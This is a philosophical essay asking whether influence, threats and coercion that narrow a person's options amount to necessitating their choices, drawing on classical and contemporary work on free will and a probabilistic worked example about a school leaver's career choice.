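# Does Control over a Person's Options Amount to Necessitation? Coercion, Manipulation and Free Will

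## Prior influence, options and the free will debate

Free will is the control people ordinarily think they have over their choices and actions, and praise and blame seem to depend on it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what this control is and whether anyone has it. Much of the difficulty comes from prior influence, which is anything before a choice that affects it, such as upbringing, education, threats, persuasion or covert interference. Everyone is subject to some of these influences, and it is hard to say when they leave a person free.

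In *Free Will* (Steward and Law, 2023), an interview with the philosopher Stephen Law, Helen Steward of the University of Leeds illustrates the problem with a man who steals his neighbour's car. On the common-sense view, as Law puts it, nobody held a gun to the thief's head, pulled his strings like a puppet's or steered him by remote control, so he chose freely and can deserve punishment. Steward then sets out the case against this view. The man stole because he is the sort of person who will take a car if he thinks he can get away with it. Heredity and upbringing made him that way, and neither was his doing. Steward considers the reply that a ten-year-old can choose friends and so help shape the adult he or she becomes. But that choice depends on the character the child already has, which heredity and upbringing also explain. On this argument, the theft is ultimately explained by things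 for which nobody could blame the thief.

Aristotle ran into the same regress, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002). He called a man the father of his actions, and he answered the worry about character by pointing out that people form their characters through earlier choices. This answer is plausible but incomplete, because those earlier choices also had a source that needs explaining.

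Steward rejects the argument she has stated because it treats a person like a cup on a desk, whose properties, together with outside forces, dictate what it does next. She thinks people are different because they can settle things, meaning they can make the world go one way when it really could have gone another. Character influences what they do, often strongly, and circumstances rule some actions out altogether (nobody on top of Scafell, a mountain in the north of England, can steal a car in the next five minutes). But she thinks people still have a range of options.

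Law objects that a thief is a physical object, and physical objects obey the laws of nature. Steward agrees that the laws apply to people without exception, but she doubts that all of them together are enough to dictate what a person does, when they might only constrain it. In *Laws Loosened*, Steward (2022) compares them with the laws of a country, which forbid a great deal but don't lay down every movement of every citizen. Even when they demand a positive act, such as registering a birth, the parents may have 42 days to do it. She also imagines a world with a single law of nature, under which anything red turns blue after ten seconds and red again ten seconds later. The law has no exceptions and involves no probabilities, yet it leaves nearly everything else in that world open.

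The imaginary world shows that strict laws need not jointly fix the future. It does not show that our own laws leave the future open, and Steward does not claim that it does. She objects that her opponents assume, without argument, that our laws fix it. She also considers what brings about the actual outcome if the laws allow several. Chance would be a poor answer, because a theft that happened by chance is no more the thief's own than one his upbringing forced on him. Her answer is that things with powers of their own, including people, bring about the outcome. It is fair to ask whether this is an explanation or only a name for one.

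### Determinism and the views about it

Steward rejects a form of determinism. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) defines determinism as the thesis that the past and the laws of nature determine a unique future. More exactly, he calls a world deterministic if it is the only possible world with its past and its laws. If such a world were returned to any earlier moment and ran again under the same laws, everything would happen as it did before. Earlier conditions necessitate an act when, given those conditions and the laws of nature, the act had to occur.

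Determinism is the claim that the past and the laws of nature fix what people do. It is easy to confuse with fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen whatever anyone does, but a determinist can allow that what people do makes all the difference to what happens. Determinism also differs from predictability, although the French mathematician Laplace famously described it by imagining an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the two are "simply not logically connected at all" for any predictor that people could build or be. A system that follows strict laws can still be impossible to forecast, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later.

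The distinction that matters more for the car thief is that determinism concerns the state of the whole world, and an upbringing is only a small part of it. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when the football comes on. He is a bit thirsty, and he remembers other Saturdays with pleasure. These facts guarantee that he will get up only if nothing interferes, such as a phone call with terrible news or an asteroid about to hit the house. The list of possible interferences is endless, and it might have to include Ted's deciding against the beer. The state of the entire world in 1900, together with deterministic laws, would guarantee that he gets up, but thirst and habit alone do not. So observing that upbringings shape people isn't enough to show that a bad upbringing necessitated the theft. The argument must either include the whole state of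 the world or give some special reason for thinking that this influence, in this case, ruled out every alternative.

Law suggests an argument for determinism from experience. When a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers look for something that is pulling on it, and they typically find another body that obeys the same laws, so perhaps everything does. Steward answers that planets are an unusually orderly sample. In an example she takes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, someone drops a hundred-dollar bill in St Mark's Square in Venice, and nobody can work out where it will land, even knowing the speed and direction of the wind. This weakens Law's generalisation, but it is not evidence that the banknote's path was open, because unpredictable things can be fully determined.

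Physics does not decide the matter either. Quantum mechanics has not refuted determinism, although many people believe it has. Its central equation is deterministic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains, and chance comes in only on some interpretations of what happens during a measurement. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm worked out a fully deterministic version whose predictions match those of the standard non-relativistic theory, though nobody has yet extended it satisfactorily to the rest of particle physics.

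Most of the debate is about what would follow if determinism were true. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even then. Because philosophers usually take free will to be necessary for moral responsibility, they sometimes state compatibilism as a claim about responsibility and determinism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) notes. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus held an early form of the view, on which an act is up to you when it comes about through your own choice, whatever caused that choice. Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Its main attraction is that nobody now alive can change the distant past or the laws of nature, and if those fix what everyone does, it is hard to see what is left for anyone to decide.

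Libertarianism combines incompatibilism with the claim that people have free will, which together imply that determinism is false. It is unrelated to the political doctrine of the same name. Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, may have been the first clear libertarian. He held that a person who acts freely can either do the thing or not do it, even given everything that has shaped them. Other philosophers think that nobody has free will, and many of them are also incompatibilists.

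Steward is an unusual libertarian because she holds that determinism would rule out all action, by animals such as goats as well as by people. Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, doubts that she has shown this. Steward herself accepts that a car can demolish a wall even though facts about the speed and force of the impact are enough to bring the wall down. Beebee asks why physical conditions that are enough to move a person's arm should then show that the person didn't move it. She concedes, however, that how strong an argument Steward needs depends on what her reader already believes. A reader who thinks that laws fix either the future or its exact probabilities will demand a very good argument, because for that reader Steward's view puts the existence of action in doubt. A reader without that belief would have to give up much less to agree with her.

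Libertarians are a minority among philosophers. PhilPeople's *Free will* reports that, of the 1,758 people who answered the question in a 2020 survey, about 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% libertarianism, and 11% the view that there is no free will.

### Why responsibility is at stake

Van Inwagen points out that in everyday speech, saying Sally signed a contract of her own free will means only that nobody threatened her into it. By that standard, the car thief acted of his own free will, as most people do most of the time, whether or not determinism is true. Philosophers must therefore be worried about something else, largely blame.

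"Responsible" can mean having a duty, as when a man is responsible for his daughter's education, or being at fault, as when he is responsible for her poor education. Only fault is in question here. In the sense most common in the free will debate, a person is morally responsible for an act when they deserve blame for it if it was wrong, or praise if it went beyond what anyone could reasonably expect of them. Thomas Hobbes, a seventeenth-century compatibilist, defended punishment partly on the ground that it deters and reforms. Determinism is no obstacle to that, since a thief whose upbringing made him a thief may still respond to the prospect of prison. But determinism does seem to threaten the idea that he deserves punishment just because of what he did. Resentment and ostracism are also hard treatment, and they seem unfair if the act was not up to him.

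Van Inwagen would like to drop the phrase "free will" entirely, and he splits the old problem into two questions. If determinism is true, is a person who is deciding between two courses of action able to take each of them? And if nobody in that position ever is, has anything ever been anyone's fault? He answers no to the second question, because something is a person's fault only if the person should have done something and didn't, and it makes no sense to tell people that they ought to do what they are unable to do.

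### Options, necessitation and blame

Three questions about an act are easily confused: how many options the person had, meaning courses of action open to them at the time; whether earlier conditions necessitated what they did; and whether they are responsible for it. Some cases show that having only one option does not establish that the act was bound to happen or that the person is not responsible for it.

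Luke, an agoraphobic discussed in the literature on ability, cannot go outside or even bring himself to choose to. With his phobia held fixed, staying in is his only option, and few people would blame him for it. But the phobia leaves open most of what he does indoors. He may read or telephone his sister, and the example doesn't specify that the past and the laws of nature determine which. Jones is a voter in an example that the philosopher John Martin Fischer adapted from Harry Frankfurt. A surgeon has secretly fitted Jones's brain with a device that will make him vote for Clinton if he shows any sign of voting for Bush. Jones votes for Clinton for his own reasons, and the device never intervenes. With the device held fixed, he had only one option, as Luke did, but Fischer thinks he is fully responsible for his vote. Critics have disputed this verdict for decades, and some deny that Jones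 lacked an alternative.

If a random event in the brain produced someone's choice, earlier conditions did not necessitate it, but this hardly makes the person more responsible. In a deterministic world, a diner with two dishes on the menu would get whichever she chose, so a compatibilist can say that she has two options even though the past has already fixed her order. An incompatibilist will answer that she has only one if the past is held fixed. They count her options differently because "could have done otherwise" has more than one sense.

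Several kinds of prior influence can seem to leave a person with only one option. A threat might do this by making every alternative so bad that no sensible person would choose it. Covert manipulation might do it by changing someone's desires or beliefs until only one course appeals to them. A settled character might do it without anyone interfering, when everything a person cares about favours one course and they can find no reason for any other.

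The influence of character need not be sinister. Steward (2009), in *The Truth in Compatibilism and the Truth of Libertarianism*, describes Joe, who is deciding whether to move in with his girlfriend. He loves her, he hates his bedsit, her flat is nicer and closer to his work, the move would save him money, and he can think of nothing against it. Many libertarians would insist that Joe could still have decided at that moment not to move in. Steward thinks that he very likely could not have, and that the power to make a decision he had no reason to make would have been worth nothing to him. She argues that he needed only the power not to make the decision just then. If she is right, Joe's reasons left him only one sensible decision but did not necessitate his making it when he did. A compatibilist might agree that Joe was free but see no need for this extra power.

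Nobody is influencing Joe. But someone with enough control over another person could leave that person only one option, by making a threat worse or by manipulating more of what they want. The question is whether control that leaves only one option amounts to necessitating the act and, if it does not, how it affects the person's freedom and responsibility.

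## The argument from a narrowed range to a single option

Parents, teachers and governments all steer people, and they can do it gently or hard. This suggests an argument that enough control over someone's options amounts to necessitating what they do:

1. Prior influence narrows the range of options open to a person.
2. Stronger influence of the same kind narrows the range further.
3. Nothing stops this narrowing before only one option is left.
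4. When only one option is left, the influence necessitates what the person does.
5. Therefore influence of a familiar kind necessitates what people do once it is strong enough.

Some people draw the larger conclusion that ordinary upbringing and persuasion must already take away people's freedom, because they are weaker forms of the same thing. The four premises would not support that conclusion even if they were all true. Much of the trouble with the premises comes from the word "narrows".

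### Ways of losing an option

Ruth is about to leave school and has thought about five careers: her parents' building firm, nursing, teaching, the police and music. Her parents want her in the firm. They could make nursing impossible by hiding the letter that offers her a place until the deadline passes. They could deter her from choosing it by telling her she would have to move out and never come back. They could also have made it unthinkable years ago by bringing her up to find the idea shameful. There may also be careers she has never heard of because nobody around her mentioned them.

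It is natural to say that Ruth has fewer options in each case, but her situation differs. The hidden letter removes nursing regardless of what she wants, but does nothing to make her join the firm. Even if her parents hid four letters, leaving the firm as the only career, she could still refuse to join it. Under the threat, nursing stays possible, and people sometimes accept terrible consequences. A career she has never thought of is open in the sense that nothing would stop her if she chose it. She can't choose it while she is unaware of it, but one conversation with a careers adviser would change that. If nursing is unthinkable, she has the information and the opportunity but still can't bring herself to choose it, like Luke, the agoraphobic who cannot choose to go outside.

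The argument works only if "narrows" has the same sense throughout. Hiding letters and locking doors can plausibly narrow Ruth's options to one, but they don't necessitate anything she chooses. A more severe threat makes the alternatives to complying worse, which leaves open whether an alternative can ever be so bad that a person is unable to choose it. The fourth premise is true only if the influence removes everything else that Ruth could bring herself to do, and it is much less obvious that increasing ordinary pressure does this.

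### Whether a person can always refrain

*Leibniz on Agential Contingency and Inclining but not Necessitating Reasons* (Garcia, 2022) quotes a letter in which Leibniz, the seventeenth-century German philosopher, illustrates the point at which only one option remains. He describes someone in a narrow street between two high walls, where only one path is possible, and says this represents necessity. But a person in such a street can presumably stand still, and Leibniz himself held that the will can suspend its action completely.

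According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will*, the medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus accepted that a person's alternatives can be more or less restricted, and that nobody can will something in which they see no good. Yet he held that even a soul in heaven, looking at God and seeing nothing but good, could refrain from willing what it saw, because nothing except the will is ever the total cause of what the will does. If Scotus was right, the third premise is false, because however much a person's options are narrowed, at least two remain: to will the thing or not to.

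There are two problems with relying on this. First, someone persuaded by the narrowing argument will deny Scotus's claim about the will, and he defended it by introspection, which is a poor way to rule out causes that a person doesn't notice. Second, refraining is sometimes what the influence produces. Luke can easily refrain from going outside, but he is unable to go. And if Ruth's parents arranged for her to join the firm on Monday unless she objected, doing nothing would be the same as giving in. So a person under pressure can often refrain, which is worth remembering whenever someone claims to have had "no choice", but we can't assume that refraining is always possible or always a way of resisting.

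### The example in numbers

Suppose that before Ruth's parents say anything, she has a 0.40 chance of choosing the firm, 0.30 of nursing, 0.15 of teaching, 0.10 of the police and 0.05 of music. These must be objective chances, meaning the likelihood of each choice given the entire past and the laws of nature. Statistics about school leavers like Ruth are not enough, because forty in every hundred might join a family firm even if earlier conditions necessitated each of their choices. Her parents then start pressing her to join the firm. The table is based on the assumption that this pressure shrinks the other four chances by the same proportion.

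| Career | No pressure | Some pressure | Heavy pressure | Necessitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family firm | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Nursing | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Teaching | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.00025 | 0 |
| Police | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.00017 | 0 |
| Music | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.00008 | 0 |
| Careers with some chance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Only in the last column could Ruth not have chosen otherwise, given everything that came before. (A zero chance does not always mean impossibility. A dart that lands at random had a zero chance of hitting exactly the point it hit. With only five careers this complication need not arise, and zero in the table means that the choice cannot happen.)

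The bottom row is awkward for the argument. All five careers remain possible as one becomes more and more likely, and then the other four become impossible together. The number of options does not fall gradually, so the move to a single option is not just one more step in a series. Some influences, such as the hidden letters, do remove options one at a time, but pressure that makes a choice more and more likely need not remove any.

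Whether more pressure would ever bring Ruth to the last column depends on how the pressure works. Her chance of ending up outside the firm starts at 0.60. If each family quarrel lowered it by 0.10, it would reach zero after six quarrels. If each quarrel halved it, it would be about 0.0006 after ten and would never reach zero. We can't tell which pattern is true from the idea of increasing pressure alone, so the third premise is a factual claim that needs evidence.

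A record without exceptions is weak evidence of necessitation. If 1,000 school leavers in exactly Ruth's position, under heavy pressure, chose independently, and each had a 0.999 probability of joining the family firm, the probability that all of them joined would be 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. An observer who saw no exceptions might easily conclude that the pressure was irresistible. It would take about 3,000 school leavers to give a 95% chance of seeing even one who went elsewhere, and outside thought experiments nobody has that many people in exactly the same position.

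A determinist will say that the first three columns never describe anyone. Given the whole past, Ruth's chance of joining the firm was either 1 or 0 before her parents said anything. On that view, she only ever had one option given that past, so her parents did not reduce five options to one, and a gentle upbringing would have necessitated her choice as completely as a harsh one. The argument then adds nothing to the case for determinism. If determinism is false, the first three columns may describe some people, and the argument has to show that pressure can move someone into the fourth.

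Even in the fourth column, the pressure alone would not necessitate Ruth's choice, just as thirst alone did not guarantee Ted's trip to the fridge. Her less dutiful brother might hear the same speeches and still leave for music college.

Some philosophers doubt that choices have chances as definite as the ones in the table. Vicens (2015), in *Objective Probabilities of Free Choice*, considers two arguments for such chances: that our reasons feel as if they push us with particular strengths, and that probabilities would give reasons a place in the ordinary causal order. She finds that neither introspection nor the metaphysics of causation supports precise figures. Conti, in *Against an Argument for Objective Probabilities of Undetermined Choices*, argues against the common inference that if a person is more motivated to choose one thing, there is an objective probability of their choosing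 it. If these critics are right, 0.90 and 0.999 do not describe real chances. The last column would still differ from the others, because that distinction depends only on what could and could not have happened.

### Inclining without necessitating

The phrase "incline without necessitating", best known from Leibniz, is an old formula for motives whose influence falls short of necessity. Leibniz did not mean the kind of influence Ruth is under in the first three columns, although the phrase sounds like a description of it.

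In section 13 of his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (Early Modern Texts translation), Leibniz distinguishes what is certain from what is necessary. A truth is absolutely necessary if denying it leads to a contradiction, as in geometry. Anyone who understood Julius Caesar completely would see why he was sure to cross the Rubicon rather than stop, but his decision was not absolutely necessary, because the idea of his stopping contains no contradiction. Stopping was impossible only given what had gone before.

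Modern incompatibilists worry that the past makes it impossible for a person to act otherwise. In that sense, Caesar's past necessitated his crossing of the Rubicon, and the reasons that Leibniz said incline us without necessitating do necessitate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz* classes him as a compatibilist, for whom free acts are fully determined but could have been otherwise if God had created a different world. *Moral Necessity* (Adams 2004) cites a late letter in which Leibniz wrote that "every mind follows the strongest inclination".

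Garcia thinks that most scholars have read Leibniz's view as weaker than it was. If freedom required only that doing otherwise involve no contradiction, the image of the narrow street would have no point, since walking through a wall involves no contradiction either. On Garcia's reading, a free person does what she judges best out of several options, any of which she could have brought about if she had judged it best instead. Suppose Ruth's parents persuade her so thoroughly that she is certain to choose the firm, but she would have gone into nursing if she had concluded that nursing was better. Surprisingly, she may then be free in Leibniz's sense even in the last column, because persuasion works through her conclusions, whereas the walls of the street would have kept her on the path whatever she concluded.

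The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave the idea a libertarian meaning. In *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he compared motives to advice, which a person is free to take or not, and to advocates pleading before a judge who alone gives the verdict. He thought that, without a way to measure a motive's strength before the decision, saying the strongest motive always wins proves nothing, because "strongest" would just mean "the one that won".

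Reid also considered influences that do more than advise. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia's *Free Will* entry, he argued that a decision must be caused either by the person whose decision it is or by some other being. If another being caused it, directly or through instruments under its control, the act belongs to that being and "is solely imputed to him". So if Ruth's parents caused her decision, joining the firm was their act. This is a clear account of the last column, but it assigns the act entirely to one being or another, so it offers little help with the difference between 0.40 and 0.999.

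Like Reid, the contemporary philosopher Timothy O'Connor believes that people themselves cause their free decisions, and that this is more than their beliefs and desires causing them. Buckareff (2011), in *How Does Agent-Causal Power Work?*, quotes his account of what influences do. At any time, each decision that is causally possible for a person has an objective probability between 0 and 1, and this probability "varies continuously as the agent is impacted by internal and external influences". On this account, reasons affect how likely a person is to make a given decision, but the person still causes it.

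O'Connor's range excludes 0 and 1. Pressure can raise or lower Ruth's chance of joining the firm within that range as long as other decisions are possible for her. When no other decision is possible, her chance falls outside the range. *Degrees of Freedom* (2009), O'Connor's paper, treats freedom as varying along several dimensions but depending on an underlying capacity that a person either has or lacks. This fits the table well. Under heavy pressure Ruth still has the capacity to decide for herself, though she is less free than she was.

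Buckareff argues that agent-causal theory is incoherent. When salt dissolves in water, the salt's solubility and the water's power to dissolve it jointly produce the result, and it would be odd to add that the salt itself contributed something beyond its properties. He thinks the same is true of people. If Ruth can cause a decision only because she has certain powers and reasons, then those powers and reasons produce the decision, and Ruth is not a separate cause of it. Agent-causal theorists reply that agents, not their properties, do things, and that the properties are only relevant to what agents do. If Buckareff is right, the pressure that gives Ruth a new reason can help produce her decision, and Reid's picture of advocates before a judge is misleading.

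That would still not make the decision necessary. Philosophers once commonly assumed that a cause must guarantee its effect, but since quantum physics and a 1971 essay by Elizabeth Anscombe, most have accepted that it need not. The parents' pressure can be both the cause of Ruth's decision to join the firm and the right explanation of it, even though there was a chance that the pressure would fail. I suspect the narrowing argument is appealing partly because people confuse causing a decision with making it necessary.

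### Whether near-certainty is as bad as certainty

For Ruth's parents, pressure that works 999 times in 1,000 is practically as good as pressure that always works. This can make it seem that the one failure in 1,000 makes no difference to Ruth either.

Many libertarians disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes Leo, who is deciding whether to tell the truth or lie. The example illustrates a theory on which both decisions are open to him as long as each has a chance above zero. By that standard, nursing is open to Ruth, since it has a 0.0005 chance.

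The same entry contains a reply to this that uses the case of Elena, who is choosing between two courses of action. Suppose that her decision would not be up to her if her thoughts and reasons determined it. It is hard to see how adding a chance that different thoughts will cause a different decision would give her more control, since it adds only the possibility of a different outcome. This is a serious objection to theories on which mental events alone cause decisions. But it does not depend on the size of the chance, and it would apply equally if Elena's chances were even. It therefore gives no reason to think that Ruth is worse off under heavy pressure than under none.

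Another objection is based on a thought experiment by van Inwagen. Alice tells the truth when she could have lied, and God then repeatedly returns the universe to its earlier state and lets it run again. As the number of replays grows, the proportion in which she lies seems bound to settle at some figure, which would be the objective probability of her lying. A further premise is that an act with a definite probability cannot be free. Most critics, including O'Connor, reject that premise. Buchak (2013), in *Free Acts and Chance*, instead denies that the replays would have to reveal a definite probability.

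*A New Role for Rollbacks* uses the replays to argue that objective probabilities undermine the ability to act otherwise, because they make certain overall patterns of choice so improbable. In a million replays at 0.999, Ruth would choose another career about 1,000 times, and the probability of her doing so fewer than 800 or more than 1,200 times is below one in a million. Each replay gives her the same chance of choosing another career, whatever happened in the others, so none has to compensate for the rest, even though the stable total can make it look as if something constrains her. The argument would also count against Ruth's freedom at 0.40, before her parents had said anything. If it succeeds, the threat to her freedom comes from having fixed chances at all, not from the pressure. Thyssen and Wenmackers (2020), in *Degrees of freedom*, likewise treat statistical determinism as a challenge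 to freedom separate from ordinary determinism.

A better reason to worry about near-certainty is that it would be strange if Ruth were completely free at 0.999 and not free at all at 1, when no one could tell the two situations apart. The drop is less abrupt if freedom comes in degrees, but the degree can't simply be the chance of doing otherwise. A witness who is 99.9% likely to tell the truth would then be less free than a habitual liar who could go either way, and would presumably deserve less credit for her honesty. It seems to matter where the high probability came from. The philosopher Alfred Mele points out that people's past decisions affect how likely they are to act in certain ways now, so they can be partly responsible for those chances. The witness may have made herself reliable, whereas Ruth's parents were mostly responsible for how likely she was to act as she did.

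### From extreme cases to ordinary ones

Even if some pressure would raise Ruth's chance of joining the firm to 1, it would not follow that all pressure necessitates. A heavy enough load will snap a rope, but a lighter load doesn't partly snap it. The broader conclusion that ordinary influence already takes away people's freedom often rests only on this mistaken inference from some pressure to all pressure.

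A more careful defender might say that weak influences never act alone. When Ruth's parents press her only gently, her temperament, friends and schooling supply the rest of the influence, and together they always add up to 1. That could be true, but it is the determinism Steward rejects, and the case of extreme pressure is no evidence for it.

It is a similar mistake to think that people are more to blame for a choice simply because they had more options. Blame depends on how good the alternatives were and how hard it was to take them. Suppose that the firm bribes safety inspectors, and that Ruth knows she will be handling the payments. If she could not have done anything else, many people would excuse her (although Fischer's view of Jones, the voter with the device in his brain, shows that not everyone would). It does not follow that she would be a little to blame if she had two options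 and more to blame if she had five. If her only alternative was a decent job as a nurse, she seems fully to blame for choosing the bribes, and adding teaching, the police and music would not make her any guiltier. She is much less to blame if her only alternative was sleeping in the street in January, and three more ways of being homeless would not change that.

Responsibility can still come in degrees. *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (Sehon 2008) starts from weakness of will and addiction, where we often judge people to be neither wholly free nor wholly unfree. Mele gives the example of a small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy. The boy deserves some credit even if there was a chance he would grab it, though less than an adult who resists a serious temptation.

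Pressure can reduce Ruth's responsibility in this way without removing any of her options. Years of her parents' speeches may have left her tired, guilty and unsure of her own judgment. If so, we would blame her less for taking the job than we would blame a cousin who took it for the money, even if the same five careers were open to both. But if Ruth resists the pressure and goes into nursing, she deserves more credit than someone whose parents never minded what she did.

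## What a threat does to a person's options

If Ruth had joined the firm after her parents threatened to put her out of the house, she might well have said that she had no choice. People who give in to threats often say this, and others usually accept it as an excuse. If it were literally true, threats would be a familiar influence that leaves a person only one option, as the narrowing argument requires. But "I had no choice" can mean several things, and a person who says it truthfully may still have been able to refuse.

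### Force and threats

Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes physical coercion from volitional coercion. In physical coercion, force determines how someone's body moves. In volitional coercion, the coercer arranges someone's situation, usually by a threat, so that she has to act in a certain way to avoid harm. Frankfurt's *Coercion and moral responsibility* (1988, first published in 1973) gives an example of physical coercion in which one man squeezes another's wrist until he drops the knife he is holding. The man with the knife has not performed an action, because his fingers opened regardless of what he wanted.

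A threat normally works only if the victim understands it, believes it and decides to comply. It can't physically open a person's fingers, and it is useless against someone who is asleep. Bagnoli (2018) argues in *Claiming responsibility for actions under duress* that coercion by threat, unlike physical coercion, succeeds only if the victim takes part in it by deliberating.

People who want to control others often combine physical constraints with threats. A prison has walls as well as penalties for escaping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes a bouncer who tells a customer to leave the bar or he will throw her out, and who is strong enough to do it. She will end up outside whatever she decides, and the entry suggests that if she walks out, this may be no more voluntary than if he had carried her. That seems right about her leaving, which was the bouncer's decision.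 But his strength did not necessitate her walking, because she could have made him carry her. Someone can therefore make an outcome inevitable without making any particular act of the victim's inevitable.

### Acting from fear

In the *Summa Theologica*, the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas described a "necessity of coercion", which exists when an agent forces someone "so that he is not able to do the contrary". He thought this necessity was completely opposed to the will, so that nothing coerced in this sense, such as being dragged along by others, could also be voluntary.

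Aquinas did not think threats produce this necessity. If they did, the narrowing argument would be right about them. He held that a person who acts from fear of violence, or to avoid it, still acts voluntarily, and he took his reasoning largely from Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses a ship's captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody throws cargo away for its own sake, but any sensible captain would do it to save the ship and everyone aboard. Aristotle called such acts mixed, and thought they were more like voluntary acts than involuntary ones, because the captain chooses the act when he does it and the movement of his limbs starts with him. He discussed a similar case, in which a tyrant holds a man's family and the man does something shameful to save them.

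Aquinas added that acts happen at particular times and places. Considered apart from the storm, losing the cargo is against the captain's will, but during the storm he wants it gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes this as a distinction between the particular act, which is voluntary, and acting from fear in general, which is not. The captain also had the option throughout of keeping the cargo, though he would probably have drowned.

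Thomas Hobbes used the same example in *Leviathan*. He said that the man who throws his goods into the sea does so very willingly and could refuse if he wanted to, so the act is free. He even held that agreements made out of fear are valid. In 1645 he debated free will with John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop, and they disagreed partly about whether compulsion and necessity are the same thing. Hobbes said they are different. In his view, fear compels a man when it makes him willing to do something, whereas a man who acts from love or revenge is free from compulsion. But he thought that causes necessitate all these acts, and that the acts are still free.

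Bramhall replied that "compelled", in its strict sense, applies only when an outside force moves someone whose will resists as much as it can. He also thought that freedom from compulsion was not enough for liberty, because a choice necessitated by earlier causes is not free even if nobody has threatened the person making it. Hobbes disagreed, since he thought that necessity was everywhere and harmless to freedom, but threats have no special power to necessitate in either man's argument.

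### What a threat removes

Most modern accounts of coercion start from Robert Nozick's 1969 article on the subject. Suppose that a robber says "your money or your life" to a woman in the street. On a simplified version of Nozick's definition, he coerces her out of keeping her money if and only if all of these are true:

- He aims to stop her from keeping it.
- He tells her he will do something that would make keeping it worse for her than giving it up.
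- She finds this credible.
- She gives up the money.
- Part of her reason is to make it less likely that he will carry out the threat.

On this definition, coercion always succeeds. If the woman runs away, the robber has only attempted to coerce her. Kiener points out that the same is true if she thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity. Most philosophers, though not all, accept this condition. It implies that nobody has ever resisted coercion, just as nobody has ever survived a fatal accident. This is true by definition and is no evidence that anyone was unable to resist a threat.

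Before the robber appeared, the woman could keep both her money and her life, but now she can keep only one of them. Joel Feinberg made the same point by saying that the coercer closes the option of refusing without suffering the penalty. She can still refuse. Counted crudely, her options are the same two as before, keeping the money or giving it away, but keeping it has become much worse.

If the gun is empty and the robber would never hurt anyone, she can still keep both her money and her life, although she doesn't know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Serena Olsaretti's view that such a bluff may leave a person's freedom unchanged, because freedom depends on what the person can actually do. On this view, handing over the money is still non-voluntary, since she does it only because she finds no alternative acceptable. If Olsaretti is right, a threat can coerce someone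 without removing any of her options.

Nozick also needed to distinguish threats from offers, since a salesman too says he will do one thing if the customer pays and another if she doesn't. The usual answer is that a threat would make its recipient worse off than some baseline if she refuses, and an offer would not. A customer who refuses a holiday package is no worse off than normal, whereas a woman who refuses a robber is. But it is hard to say what is normal. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner says he will not beat him the next morning if and only if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is that nobody beats him at all. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes it a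 threat.

Most people would agree that the slave is coerced if he complies. Yet the proposal has given him an option, because he can now avoid a beating, which he could not do the day before. The owner had already taken away nearly all his options by enslaving him, but the coercive proposal did not take away any more.

*Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett 2018) uses two cases to distinguish even more clearly between being coerced and having few options. In both, a customer urgently needs a medicine and has little choice but to pay for it. In the first, a private pharmacist sells it to him for a reasonable $50. In the second, the pharmacist has a public duty to dispense it free but demands a $50 bribe. Only the corrupt pharmacist seems to coerce the customer, because only in the second case did the customer already have a right to the medicine.

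Alan Wertheimer, whose *Coercion* (1987) is the standard book on the subject, proposed a two-part test for coercion. The proposal must threaten to make the victim worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. It must also leave her no reasonable choice but to give in, which Wertheimer treated as a question of whether she is morally entitled to do so. A threatened beating might leave her no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but it would not entitle her to commit murder.

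Some philosophers reject moral tests of this kind. They point out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone, even though the threat is legitimate. Moral tests may still be the right way to decide whether a contract is binding, but they can't show that a threat necessitated anything. The customer's right to free medicine doesn't change what he is able to do at the counter, and he may still be able to refuse even if he is entitled to give in.

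### Pressure and irresistible desires

Feinberg tried to measure coercive pressure. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a university course handout on his work, arranges the ways of getting someone to act on a scale. The scale starts with compulsion, which makes the alternatives impossible, followed by threats that make the alternatives so bad that they aren't worth considering. Weaker threats, manipulation and persuasion come next, and enticements and simple requests are at the other end. The handout quotes a phrase saying that coercive pressure "forces (without necessitating) a choice".

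He defined the pressure of a threat as how bad the threatened harm would be minus how bad it would be to do what the coercer demands, both judged by the victim's own values. Suppose a woman rates the badness of betraying her comrades at 10, of pouring a cup of coffee at 1, and of the threatened harm at 6. The pressure to pour the coffee is 5. The pressure to betray her comrades is −4, so she would rather suffer the harm. If the coercer now threatens something she rates at 30, the pressure to betray them rises to 20.

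A worse threat increases the harm that follows from refusing, but no amount of threatened harm makes refusing impossible. The increase therefore only resembles the gradual one that the narrowing argument describes. Once the threatened harm is worse than meeting the demand, a rational victim will prefer to comply, and a worse threat only makes complying more obviously sensible.

Feinberg allowed that coercion and compulsion blur together in some cases. When one man forces another's arm down, the second may give way because he chooses to end the pain or because his muscles fail, and he may not know which. Deciding to stop still differs from being unable to continue, even if it is hard to find the point where one becomes the other.

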